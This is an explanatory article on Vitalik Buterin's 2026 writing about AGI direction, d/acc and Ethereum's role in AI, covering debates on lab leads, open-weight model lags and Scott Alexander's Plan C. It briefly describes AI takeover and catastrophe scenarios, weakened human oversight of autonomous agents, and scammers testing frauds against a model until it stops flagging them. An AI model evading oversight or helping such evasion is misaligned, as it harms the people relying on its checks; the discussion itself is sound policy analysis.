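# Vitalik Buterin's warning against unchecked AGI speed, and his plan for Ethereum's role in AI

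## What Buterin wrote in February 2026

Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-born Canadian programmer who co-founded Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain after Bitcoin. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which follow shared rules for accepting new entries so that no single owner can rewrite the record. Bitcoin's ledger mainly tracks payments in one currency, while Ethereum's also runs programs. In *Ethereum in 30 minutes*, Buterin (2024) presented Ethereum to developers as a decentralized world computer.

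Buterin created Ethereum at 19, according to Roberts (2023), but he does not run it, and it has no chief executive. His influence comes from his writing and from the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds and coordinates work on the network. In *The Ethereum Foundation’s Vision*, Miyaguchi and Buterin (2025) set out the foundation's priorities and described it as only one of the network's stewards. In February 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) credited his X posts from the start of that year with setting a tone for its work. Fortune (2026) likewise suggested that Ethereum would need Buterin if it was to become the backbone of global finance. Nobody has to follow what he posts, but people who build on Ethereum have reason to read it closely.

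On Monday 9 February 2026 he published one about artificial general intelligence and what Ethereum could do for AI.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. In December 2024, Coinlive reported, Buterin wrote that an AI would count as AGI if it could carry on civilization by itself, in a robot body, after all humans suddenly disappeared. He conceded that this is very hard to measure. His definition depends more on whether an AI can manage without people than on how skilled it is at any task, and he returns to that concern throughout the 2026 post.

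Most of the systems at issue today are large language models (LLMs). A developer trains an LLM to predict the next fragment of text, using an enormous body of writing, and then trains it further to follow instructions. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let outsiders send requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The company can then normally see every request. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run these open-weight models. A model running on the user's own machine is called a local model, and requests to it can stay on that machine. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as writing and testing code or buying things.

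A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. Two strangers can pay a deposit into one, and the contract will release the money only when both have signed. All the computers that check the blockchain run the same code and must reach the same result, so neither party can stop the payment by pressuring a bank, but a mistake in the code is just as hard to stop.

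A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. For example, a customer can prove that she is over 18 without disclosing her date of birth. In an October 2026 talk in Singapore, which FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026) transcribes in Chinese, Buterin described this as a step from programmable assets to programmable data. He expected most people to have used some technology of this kind within two years, perhaps without noticing.

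A trusted execution environment (TEE) serves a similar purpose. It is a sealed part of a chip that can show outsiders which program it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key, and a remote user checks the signature. The user no longer has to trust the company that operates the server, but does have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, but requires much more computation.

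### The post

Buterin opened by linking to an essay on Ethereum and AI that he had written two years earlier, and he worried that people think about the two from separate philosophical starting points. His example came from Anatoly Yakovenko, co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana. Yakovenko had suggested that Buterin work on AGI, according to RNWY's *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026). In the fullest account of the post, a blogger's point-by-point summary titled *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* (Erdscribe), Buterin thanks Yakovenko for the compliment and then objects to how he phrased the suggestion.

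Coin Edition's *Buterin Warns Against AGI Race, Pushes Decentralized AI Vision* quotes his objection that "work on AGI" is "fundamentally undifferentiated". To him, the phrase suggested a job that "someone else will do anyway two months later", where the main benefit of doing it first is a place at the top.

Buterin drew a comparison with Ethereum, his own project. Describing Ethereum as "working in finance" or "working on computing" would be accurate but would miss the reason for building it. Banks also work in finance, but the people who build Ethereum see it as different because of a choice about who controls the ledger. Buterin wanted people to talk about AGI in the same way, with the choice put first.

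Buterin gave two conditions for a good AI future. One is that it should foster human freedom and empowerment. Erdscribe and ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) both report that he had two failures in mind. In one, AIs push humanity into a kind of retirement. In the other, some people use their power to permanently disempower everyone else, through structures that nobody can overtake or escape. So an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still fail this condition if the owners were few enough and nobody could remove them.

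The other condition is that "the world does not blow up". Buterin included both scenarios in which a superintelligent AI destroys humanity and messier ones in which attack outpaces defence and no single system or person is to blame. The two conditions can conflict, because wide access to powerful models spreads power but also arms attackers. His answer is d/acc, or defensive acceleration, a policy of speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power ahead of those used to attack people or concentrate power.

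Buterin wrote little about the long term. He said that people who want to keep up with minds that think a million times faster on silicon might have to upload themselves or merge with AI, and he acknowledged that the idea was strange. He then turned to the near term, where, he wrote, "there's a lot to build", and made four proposals.

He wanted people to be able to use AI models without trusting the company that runs them or telling it who they are. His list included better software for local models and more research on cryptographic privacy for AI. He also wanted API payments that use zero-knowledge proofs to stop a provider from linking one call to the next, and client-side software to check proofs and TEE attestations from the server. He added that people would want the same things for computing that doesn't involve LLMs. Only the payments obviously involve a blockchain.

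Ethereum itself is central to Buterin's proposal for an economy of AI agents. Agents would pay for API calls, hire other agents and post security deposits that they would lose if they cheated. In time, smart contracts might help to settle disputes between them. Buterin saw this economy as a means of cooperation, not an end in itself. A single company can coordinate its own AIs by giving them orders, but AIs with different owners need another way to cooperate, and he thought payments, deposits and reputations could provide it.

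Buterin very probably named ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for registering, rating and checking AI agents, though accounts differ. The standard had gone live on the network eleven days before his post. RNWY found no direct quotation in which he named it, but Erdscribe and ForkLog, which both go through the post item by item, include it in his list, as does Cryptopolitan's *Buterin views Ethereum and AGI frameworks as philosophically alike* (2026).

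The proposal on checking software revives an old ideal of the cypherpunks, a movement that since the 1990s has looked to cryptography to protect individuals from governments and companies. Their motto is "don't trust; verify everything". Buterin illustrated the ideal with a "mountain man", a hermit who relies on nobody, and admitted that it had never been practical because people are not going to read all the code they depend on. An LLM can read that code for them. A local model could propose transactions, inspect what the user is about to sign on an application's website, audit smart contracts and explain what a formal verification (a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) does and does not guarantee. The user could also skip the website and let the model interact with the contract directly.

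He also saw human attention as the bottleneck in markets and collective decisions. He listed prediction markets (people bet on future events), decision markets (such bets guide a choice), decentralized governance, quadratic voting (each further vote on an issue costs the voter more than the last), combinatorial auctions (bidders compete for bundles of goods) and a universal barter economy. These are appealing in theory but demand more thought than participants will give. LLMs, he wrote, "remove that limitation, and massively scale human judgement". This is the boldest claim in the post, because it assumes that a model's judgement can substitute for the user's own.

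Buterin described all four proposals as being in the spirit of d/acc. He said that builders could now return to the best ideas of 2014, Ethereum's early days, with AI and zero-knowledge proofs as new tools.

He also attached a 2x2 chart. As RNWY describes it, one axis separates infrastructure from impact and the other separates surviving from thriving. Judging by the labels, the four proposals fit the four boxes fairly naturally. Private access to models and an economy for agents are infrastructure that other people would build on, while verification and better collective decisions are impact that users would notice. Privacy and verification help people survive, because both protect against someone, while the agent economy and better collective decisions help them thrive. This placement explains why the list includes two items that few people outside cryptography would think of as AI policy.

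### "Unchecked speed"

Much of the press recast the post as a warning about speed. Coinspeaker (2026) reported the next day that Buterin had warned against the "unchecked speed" of AGI development, putting those two words in quotation marks. In *Vitalik Buterin outlines how Ethereum could play a key role*, published the same day on the news site CoinDesk, Nijkerk (2026) used "unchecked speed and scale" as a paraphrase, without quotation marks. CoinDesk labels that article as partly generated with AI tools. Coinspeaker seems to have turned CoinDesk's paraphrase into a quotation, though the two articles appeared so close together that it is uncertain which came first. Unchained reported that Buterin objected to "reckless speed".

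Buterin's own words were different, and Coinspeaker quotes them correctly later in the same article. He wrote that Ethereum and his view of AGI are about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow". His complaint was that people who urge each other to work on AGI consider only the arrow's length and ignore its direction.

Suppose one laboratory halves its pace but goes on building whatever sells best, while another works at full speed on tools that let defenders find and repair security holes before attackers do. By the standard of Buterin's February post, the second is doing better because people there have chosen what to accelerate and for whose benefit, though a critic of speed itself should prefer the first. Buterin did not call for a halt in the post or propose limits on anyone's research. He wrote of "how our civilization should do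 AGI", which assumes that civilization will do it.

Buterin (2023) had already written that "not just magnitude but also direction matters" in *My techno-optimism*, his reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in praise of technology and markets. He argued that the world puts too much into some kinds of technology and too little into others, and that the pursuit of profit will not correct the imbalance without deliberate human choice. He also firmly supported technology in that essay and rejected the wish to keep the world roughly as it is.

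The reporters were still partly right, because somebody who fears that attack will outpace defence has a reason to care how fast attack improves. Later in February, ForkLog reported, Buterin wrote that the main task of the era is not to "accelerate the exponent even further" but to choose its direction and stay out of "undesirable attractors", meaning bad states that are hard for the world to leave. He was at least unenthusiastic about more speed. By November, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he had gone further and backed a slowdown in the race to build AI data centres, which he had not asked for in the February post.

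### The essay of January 2024

The essay that Buterin linked at the top of the post sorted the possible uses of AI with blockchains by the AI's role, which could be a player, an interface, the rules or the objective. He stated how confident he was in each, and The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024) reports that he rated AI as a player the most viable. In that role, AIs such as trading bots participate in a market or voting system that stays roughly as it was. According to The Block, he considered these uses "the most immediately promising and the easiest to get right", partly because AIs can take part in transactions too small to be worth a person's time.

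AI as an interface means a model between the user and the blockchain that can, for example, explain what a transaction will do before the user approves it. Buterin saw high potential in this, but also a danger. According to The Defiant, he reasoned that a scammer has unlimited access to the same model and can keep testing a fraud on it until the model no longer flags it.

In the category "AI as the rules", a model would act as a judge inside a smart contract, for instance to make a subjective decision for a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs its common funds through such contracts. Buterin called this the riskiest category. The last category, "AI as the objective", covered attempts to use a blockchain to build and maintain an AI that others could rely on. He found it intriguing but distant, and expected a single decentralized AI trusted by many applications to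 be the hardest thing to get right.

In February 2026, Buterin expanded his 2024 idea of AI as a player into an economy of agents. Much of what he proposed for markets and voting rests on the same idea. He also developed his idea of AI as an interface into a local model that proposes and checks transactions, with the larger aim that users would no longer have to trust anyone's website. His 2024 warning still applies to this model, because an attacker can download an open-weight model as easily as its user can and practise attacks on it.

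Buterin had almost dropped the AI judge. He mentioned dispute resolution only as something for later, and for collective decisions he now wrote of scaling human judgement rather than replacing it, as the AI judge would have done. He had also dropped the plan to build a decentralized AI as a goal in itself. He replaced it with private access to models that other people have built, which did not fit any of his four categories from 2024. This may be the most telling change. In 2024 he had considered how an AI might become decentralized, but he now assumed that powerful models would often run on other people's servers and asked how to use them safely.

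Buterin also changed how he sorted the material. The 2024 essay is a classification, useful mainly to people who design blockchain applications. The 2026 post starts from two conditions for the future of humanity and derives four projects from them. Unlike the essay, it therefore raises the question of whether those projects would do much to bring about the future he describes.

### Buterin's interests

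Buterin has a personal stake in that question. He holds a large amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, and his reputation is tied to the network. Users pay Ethereum's fees in ether, so agents that hire each other and lock up deposits there would tend to increase demand for it. The suggestion he was answering also came from a competitor's co-founder.

Buterin's post made modest claims for Ethereum. In Nijkerk's summary, Ethereum has an important but not exclusive role, and several items on Buterin's list, above all local models, would bring it no income. The wider industry has been less careful. In *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI*, Jones (2026) reports a survey by researchers at Yale, Harvard, Princeton and other universities, who found that crypto had "limited utility" for solving payment problems. Ethereum has the most to gain from the payments part of Buterin's plan,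 where the case for a blockchain depends on how it compares with ordinary cards and bank accounts.

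## The case against speed without direction

Buterin packed his objection to "work on AGI" into a couple of sentences. Written out, with the later steps filled in from the rest of his post, the argument runs:

1. Work on AGI is replaceable. If one person or company doesn't do it, someone else will, about two months later.
2. Joining the work therefore mainly changes who is on top.
3. People can still change what kind of AI the world gets and who controls it.
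4. Effort should go there.

He offered no evidence for the two-month figure and may have meant it loosely. But several groups now measure the gaps between AI developers, so the figure can be checked.

### Would someone else do it two months later?

Two months is about right for the largest US companies. The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's average gap between open and closed models as 8 points, or about four months. At that rate of two points a month, Google was about six weeks behind. This conversion is rough, and Google had not been so close to the lead since February.

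Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day its weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so a single figure depends a good deal on when it is measured.

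Mozilla used data from METR, a group that measures AI by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. On that measure, open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so that lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). For open models, task length doubles every 3.9 months, and if that continued they would catch up.

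The gap between open and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's best models from March (157) and April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

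| Who is behind | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | about 6 weeks (converted from 3 points) | Mantell and Stewart |
| Open-weight models, average | Epoch Capabilities Index | about 4 months | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models, trend | Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
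| Amazon Ergo, best US open model, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3, best open model in security tests | Security version of Epoch's index | 6–7 months | Barry |

Test scores probably make the followers look closer than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of tests is misleading for models from several years. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, was 130 days behind by Raschka's count, yet according to Cloutier and colleagues nobody used it for economically valuable work. They rate the open models of summer 2026 much more highly. But when Epoch gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled with well-defined tasks. Test scores can also err in the other direction,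 since companies may have reached a given score privately months before releasing anything.

Buterin's figure of two months is about right if "someone else" means another large US laboratory, but three to seven months is closer if it means anyone who can download a model.

### Many replaceable people

These figures measure how soon a rival reaches the same point while the leader keeps advancing, so they can't establish when the rival would have got there if the leader had held back. Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and seeing which approaches are worth the money. Some also practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) wrote that he has sympathy for open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere, and that he has trouble taking the label "distillation attackers" seriously.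 But to the extent that followers depend on the leader, the leader is less replaceable than a gap of two or three months suggests.

Researchers who are individually replaceable can together set the pace of AGI development. Suppose that 1,000 equally productive researchers would need two years to build AGI. If one leaves and isn't replaced, the others finish about 18 hours late. If 500 leave and aren't replaced, the work takes four years. Yet each of the 500 could have truthfully said that leaving would make hardly any difference. Real research doesn't divide this neatly, and companies do fill vacancies, which makes the effect of one departure even smaller, at least until good candidates run short. Neither complication removes the group's combined effect.

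In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that advancing AI's capabilities "burns timeline", using up time people need to prepare, and that quitting a major laboratory while raising the alarm works. A company that replaces an engineer who resigns still can't take back what the engineer has told the newspapers.

Events in September 2026 give him some support. Goertzel (2026), a veteran AGI researcher, recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry, saying that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Shortly afterwards Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to deliberately slow their models' improvement. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon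 Musk quickly signed, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. It is unclear whether the resignation was connected to the call. Goertzel thinks the call was made to fail, and he explains the episode by the difference between what benefits an individual competitor and what would benefit the group.

A company deciding alone can fairly say that "someone else will do it anyway," but this reasoning doesn't hold for the companies' joint decision, because the "someone else" is one of them. Buterin's argument therefore works better as advice to one programmer than as a claim about what the industry can do.

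### What a two-month lead is worth

Buterin seemed to treat being "the one at the top" as mostly vanity. Whether he is right depends on what the leader could do before others catch up.

George Hotz, a programmer whose company sells driver-assistance hardware, denies that AI will suddenly shoot ahead by improving itself. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he argues that physical processes limit how fast it can advance. A chip takes three months to make, suppliers send the wrong part, and a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat that no amount of intelligence can speed up. On this view, ordinary delays would erase a two-month lead in software.

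His opponents expect AI to take over AI research itself. The leader might then still be only two months ahead, but if AI made research ten times faster, that lead would equal twenty months of progress at the old pace. The leader might be able to do something irreversible before its rivals caught up. The delays Hotz describes would still apply to anything the leader wanted to manufacture, but much less to breaking into computers or finding mathematical weaknesses.

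In early December 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, following recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz (2026) commented in *AI #197* that some of what AI discovers could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. The lag of open models gives organisations time to make repairs before anyone can download a model able to find the same weaknesses. Large organisations usually need years to replace their encryption, so even a seven-month lag is short, though much better than none.

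The second step of the argument understates how much being on top can matter. Buterin's own fear of permanent domination makes sense only if it can matter a great deal. Supporters of Plan C start from the same premise, that someone will build AGI anyway, and conclude that careful companies should make sure they get there first.

### How fast AI is moving

A two-month delay is trivial if AGI is thirty years away, but it is about 15 per cent of the time left if AGI is likely to arrive before the end of 2027.

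The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Its contributors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Digg reported the same month that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can do. That is a much lower bar than beating experts. These numbers are all judgements, and the AI Futures Project bases its own mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

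Other figures measure what has already happened. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, which is steeper than that average, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. These figures measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, and are little help in predicting how soon a new one will appear. Epoch also found, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

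Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If progress comes from ideas, a few inventive people may matter disproportionately and be hard to replace. But ideas also travel more easily than data centres, and the short gaps between companies suggest that good ones spread quickly, which would make those people easier to replace.

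### The reply from e/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, launched it online with a few others in 2022. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) contains the best-known version of the argument for advancing AI quickly. He argued that people will die if AI is delayed, because the medicine and safer machines it makes possible will be delayed too.

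Taken at face value, Buterin's "two months later" helps this side. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented one death in ten, bringing it forward by two months would save roughly a million lives, which is a far greater achievement than a place at the top. The benefits probably wouldn't all come at once, given Hotz's point about factories and boats, but the saving would be much the same if each came two months sooner.

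The same method can also be used to argue against speed. Suppose people used two extra months to make AI safer, and so reduced the chance that it kills all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than one in 8,000. Nobody knows whether it would. That depends on what people did with the time, and merely waiting would probably achieve nothing. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin agreed that delay usually does great harm, but he made an exception for AI because he thought it could displace humans as the most capable beings on the planet.

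Accelerationists also dispute that people can choose a direction at all. Their argument, which Andreessen took from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that knowledge of what is useful is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it, so markets find better directions than committees do. On this view, anyone who had tried to pick the good parts of the internet in 1990 would have picked badly.

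Buterin answers with the example of solar panels. He argues that they became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to pay for the research, not because they were next on a fixed list of inventions. No planner needed to foresee the final design. The example is good but a little too favorable to his case, because engineers could track their progress by the price of solar power, which fell from year to year. Freedom from domination has no comparable measure, so people who pursue it may find out late that they have failed.

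Another difficulty with his reasoning is that if someone else would do the AGI work in two months, perhaps someone else would build the privacy tools and agent payments as well. He would reply, as he argued in 2023, that profit doesn't draw people to everything worth building. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A competitor seems unlikely to do the same work two months later. But many companies expect to make money from payments between AI agents. The case for choosing a direction is therefore strongest for the items on Buterin's list that offer little profit.

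The argument also overlooks an option, because someone who accepts that AGI work is replaceable could equally try to slow everyone down at once instead of improving AI's direction.

### Neither retired nor locked in

Buterin sets two conditions for the direction of AGI development, which are that people should keep their freedom and power and that the world should not blow up.

Ten days after the February post, Buterin suggested what losing power to AI might look like. A developer using the name Sigil had described building an autonomous AI agent, and Buterin told him he was wrong. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his reason: "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing". By feedback distance he seems to have meant how long an AI carries on before a person sees the result and can correct it.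 For now, he wrote, a long distance produces "slop" that solves nobody's problems. Retirement would also lengthen that distance, since people who check on AI once a year have in practice stopped deciding anything, even if every machine remains obedient.

People can also lose power to other people. Buterin's December 2025 essay *Balance of Power* begins with three forces that people both need and fear: big government, big business and the big mob, meaning a crowd that acts as one. Large organisations have always had economies of scale, which would let the biggest keep pulling ahead if nothing held them back. They used to be held back because they were clumsy and because their knowledge leaked out as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart to copy them. Buterin thinks modern technology has weakened both limits. Automation lets a few people run a huge operation, and a company can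 let customers use a product without letting them own, study or change it.

His remedy is to spread know-how and control more widely, by force if necessary. His examples were the European rule that made manufacturers adopt a common charging socket, bans on non-compete agreements, and tools that work with a company's product without its permission. Open-weight models also spread both. By this reasoning, shortening the lag of three to seven months is desirable because it gives any company less time to pull away from the rest. But open releases spread know-how only partly. None of the sixteen notable ones that Mozilla examined came with the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI, so people can run and adapt these models but couldn't rebuild them from scratch. The largest also need far more hardware than a household owns.

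A short lag leaves less time for repairs when a model finds a way to break encryption. Buterin knew that spreading power arms more people, but he rejected the usual conclusion that a few trusted parties should hold the most dangerous technology. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people on the open Mongolian steppe must conquer or be conquered, which leads to harsh government, while mountains and rivers protect the people who live among them and allow gentler government. D/acc is his programme for building technology that makes the world more like the mountains.

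### Two scenarios, July 2026

How much weight each condition deserves depends on how powerful AI will become, which Buterin doesn't claim to know. He discussed the question in a post on X on 11 July 2026, and RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026) summarised the post the same day. He was probably reacting to *AI 2040*, a scenario that Hotz attacked that day.

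In one of Buterin's two scenarios, superintelligent AI appears before 2040. In the other, AI is part of ordinary technical progress, and the talk of catastrophe is overblown. According to RT, he said the people who hold these two views start from very different assumptions about the speed and reach of AI, and he was not certain which view would prove right. He was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about proposals that would leave a few governments or large companies in control.

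Given this uncertainty, he suggested building things that are useful in either case, namely open-source software, better security, cryptography and formal verification. He also suggested that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs that would show AI's progress to be dangerous, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. Agreeing beforehand would help because after a disaster each side will be tempted to explain it in its own way. But such signs may not come early enough. If Hotz's opponents are right about self-improving AI, a severe economic crisis might be one of the later events.

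A well-verified program is useful whether superintelligence comes in 2028 or never, but that is also a limited argument for prioritizing it. If superintelligence does come in 2028, something else might have been much more useful, and there could be too few verified programs to make a difference. Buterin seems to have accepted some of this, since he said in July that humanity had no fully satisfactory plan for the transition.

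The scenarios were further apart in Buterin's essay of 28 November. He described one school as expecting a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, in which AI does not yet replace everything humans do. People who believe this, he wrote, will naturally want everybody to share in it, and will object to a small group in one country deciding who gets what. The other school thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world might be less than three years off, and that even without a takeover, AI will soon bring security and political problems that society needs much more time to handle. He claimed only medium confidence in anything he said and called anyone with more than that "totally crazy".

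The conclusion of the replaceability argument depends on whether AI resembles the internet. If it does, a two-month lead soon stops mattering, and it makes sense to worry about who benefits. If the other school is right, time is scarce, and a programmer who builds privacy tools instead of joining an AI lab has avoided making things worse but has not yet given anyone more time.

### AGI as a research goal

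Buterin accepts that civilisation will build AGI and wants it to choose what kind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) question whether AGI is a sensible goal at all. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, they describe six traps they think the goal leads researchers into.

Some of the traps that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe closely match Buterin's complaint. Researchers who say "AGI" seem to agree on a goal but mean different things by it. They also treat it as a purely technical target, although choosing which abilities count as intelligence involves values. Under what the paper calls "generality debt", a developer who promises a system that will do everything can put off deciding what it is for, whom it should serve and how to test it. In the "goal lottery", money, fashion and luck decide which goals win, whatever their scientific merit. The other two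 traps are bad science, which vague goals encourage, and the exclusion of people outside the field from setting its aims.

They ask researchers to state specific goals, to pursue many of them instead of one, and to involve more people in choosing. Buterin would probably agree with all three. Unlike his, their case doesn't depend on a claim about who would do the work otherwise. If AGI is a badly defined goal, it is a bad goal for a laboratory whether or not it has competitors.

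Two years of results have made it harder to argue, as they did, that chasing generality is bad for science. Buterin noted in November that AI had gone from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. But the confusion about terms that they criticised is as bad as ever. Legg's AGI can do what an ordinary person can, the AI Futures Project's can beat top experts, and Buterin's could keep civilisation going after every human has vanished. A laboratory could meet Legg's definition and still be a long way from meeting Buterin's.

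## Should careful companies race to stay ahead?

The premise that somebody will build AGI anyway can also support the opposite of Buterin's advice. On this view, the people who worry most about AGI should be the ones building it, because a company with a lead has room to slow down when the work becomes dangerous.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made this case in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*. Buterin, who has considered Alexander a hero since his teens, replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA*.

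### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for a position that he thinks has become the consensus among his fellow worriers about AI. By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, its supporters want AI companies that take alignment (making an AI's aims match human values) seriously to stop, even if they expect their rivals to keep racing. They want employees who take alignment seriously to quit, even if those employees work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. They also want countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, alone if necessary. Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

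Alexander also wants a pause, as long as everybody pauses. This is his first choice, and he calls it Plan A, adapting the labels in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Earlier in 2026, in the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he made fun of people who confuse a joint pause with a unilateral one. One speaker proposes that America and China both slow the training of new models while people keep using the existing ones. The other keeps asking what happens when China races ahead.

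Plan C is his name for what careful people should do if there is no global pause, and he thinks there probably won't be one. Many critics of *AI 2040* agree. The first two of their main objections that Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Alexander thinks that in many of the futures that turn out well, Plan A failed and Plan C worked.

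This is why he opposes quitting. Plan A needs public alarm, well-informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs AI companies full of people who care about alignment. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may help the campaign for a treaty, but she weakens the team that would matter most if the campaign failed. Alexander goes further, arguing that SURA makes even a treaty less likely. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause.

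Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives an economic reason for keeping the lead. A company can reduce risk by spending more on monitoring during training, or by delaying whenever something looks dangerous. Both cost money, and only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the followers would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause today would use up the lead before it was needed. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

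### How Plan C would work

In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously race now to widen their lead over the others as much as possible. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, or, if only one of them is left, it pauses alone. They then concentrate on making one AI as safe as they can and release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

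The time for safety work can therefore be no longer than the lead. By the measures in the previous section, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland (2026), speaking for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less hopeful. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that.

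A company might get more safety research done in three months if AI sped up the work, but it would then be relying on AIs it had not yet shown to be aligned, at a time when a mistake would do the most harm.

The companies would also have to agree on when the dangerous moment had come, and each would have a commercial reason to date it a little later than the others. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin doubts that safety commitments would survive intense competition, or that rival laboratories could cooperate once one had pulled ahead. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree.

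### Buterin's answer

Buterin compared Alexander's plan with a tweet by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur. He found the tweet openly domineering and jingoistic, and granted that Alexander's plan was wise and carefully considered by comparison. But he wrote that the two plans are "functionally" much alike, even "basically the exact same thing". Both men reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that their own side is good, and that their side must therefore build it before the bad side can.

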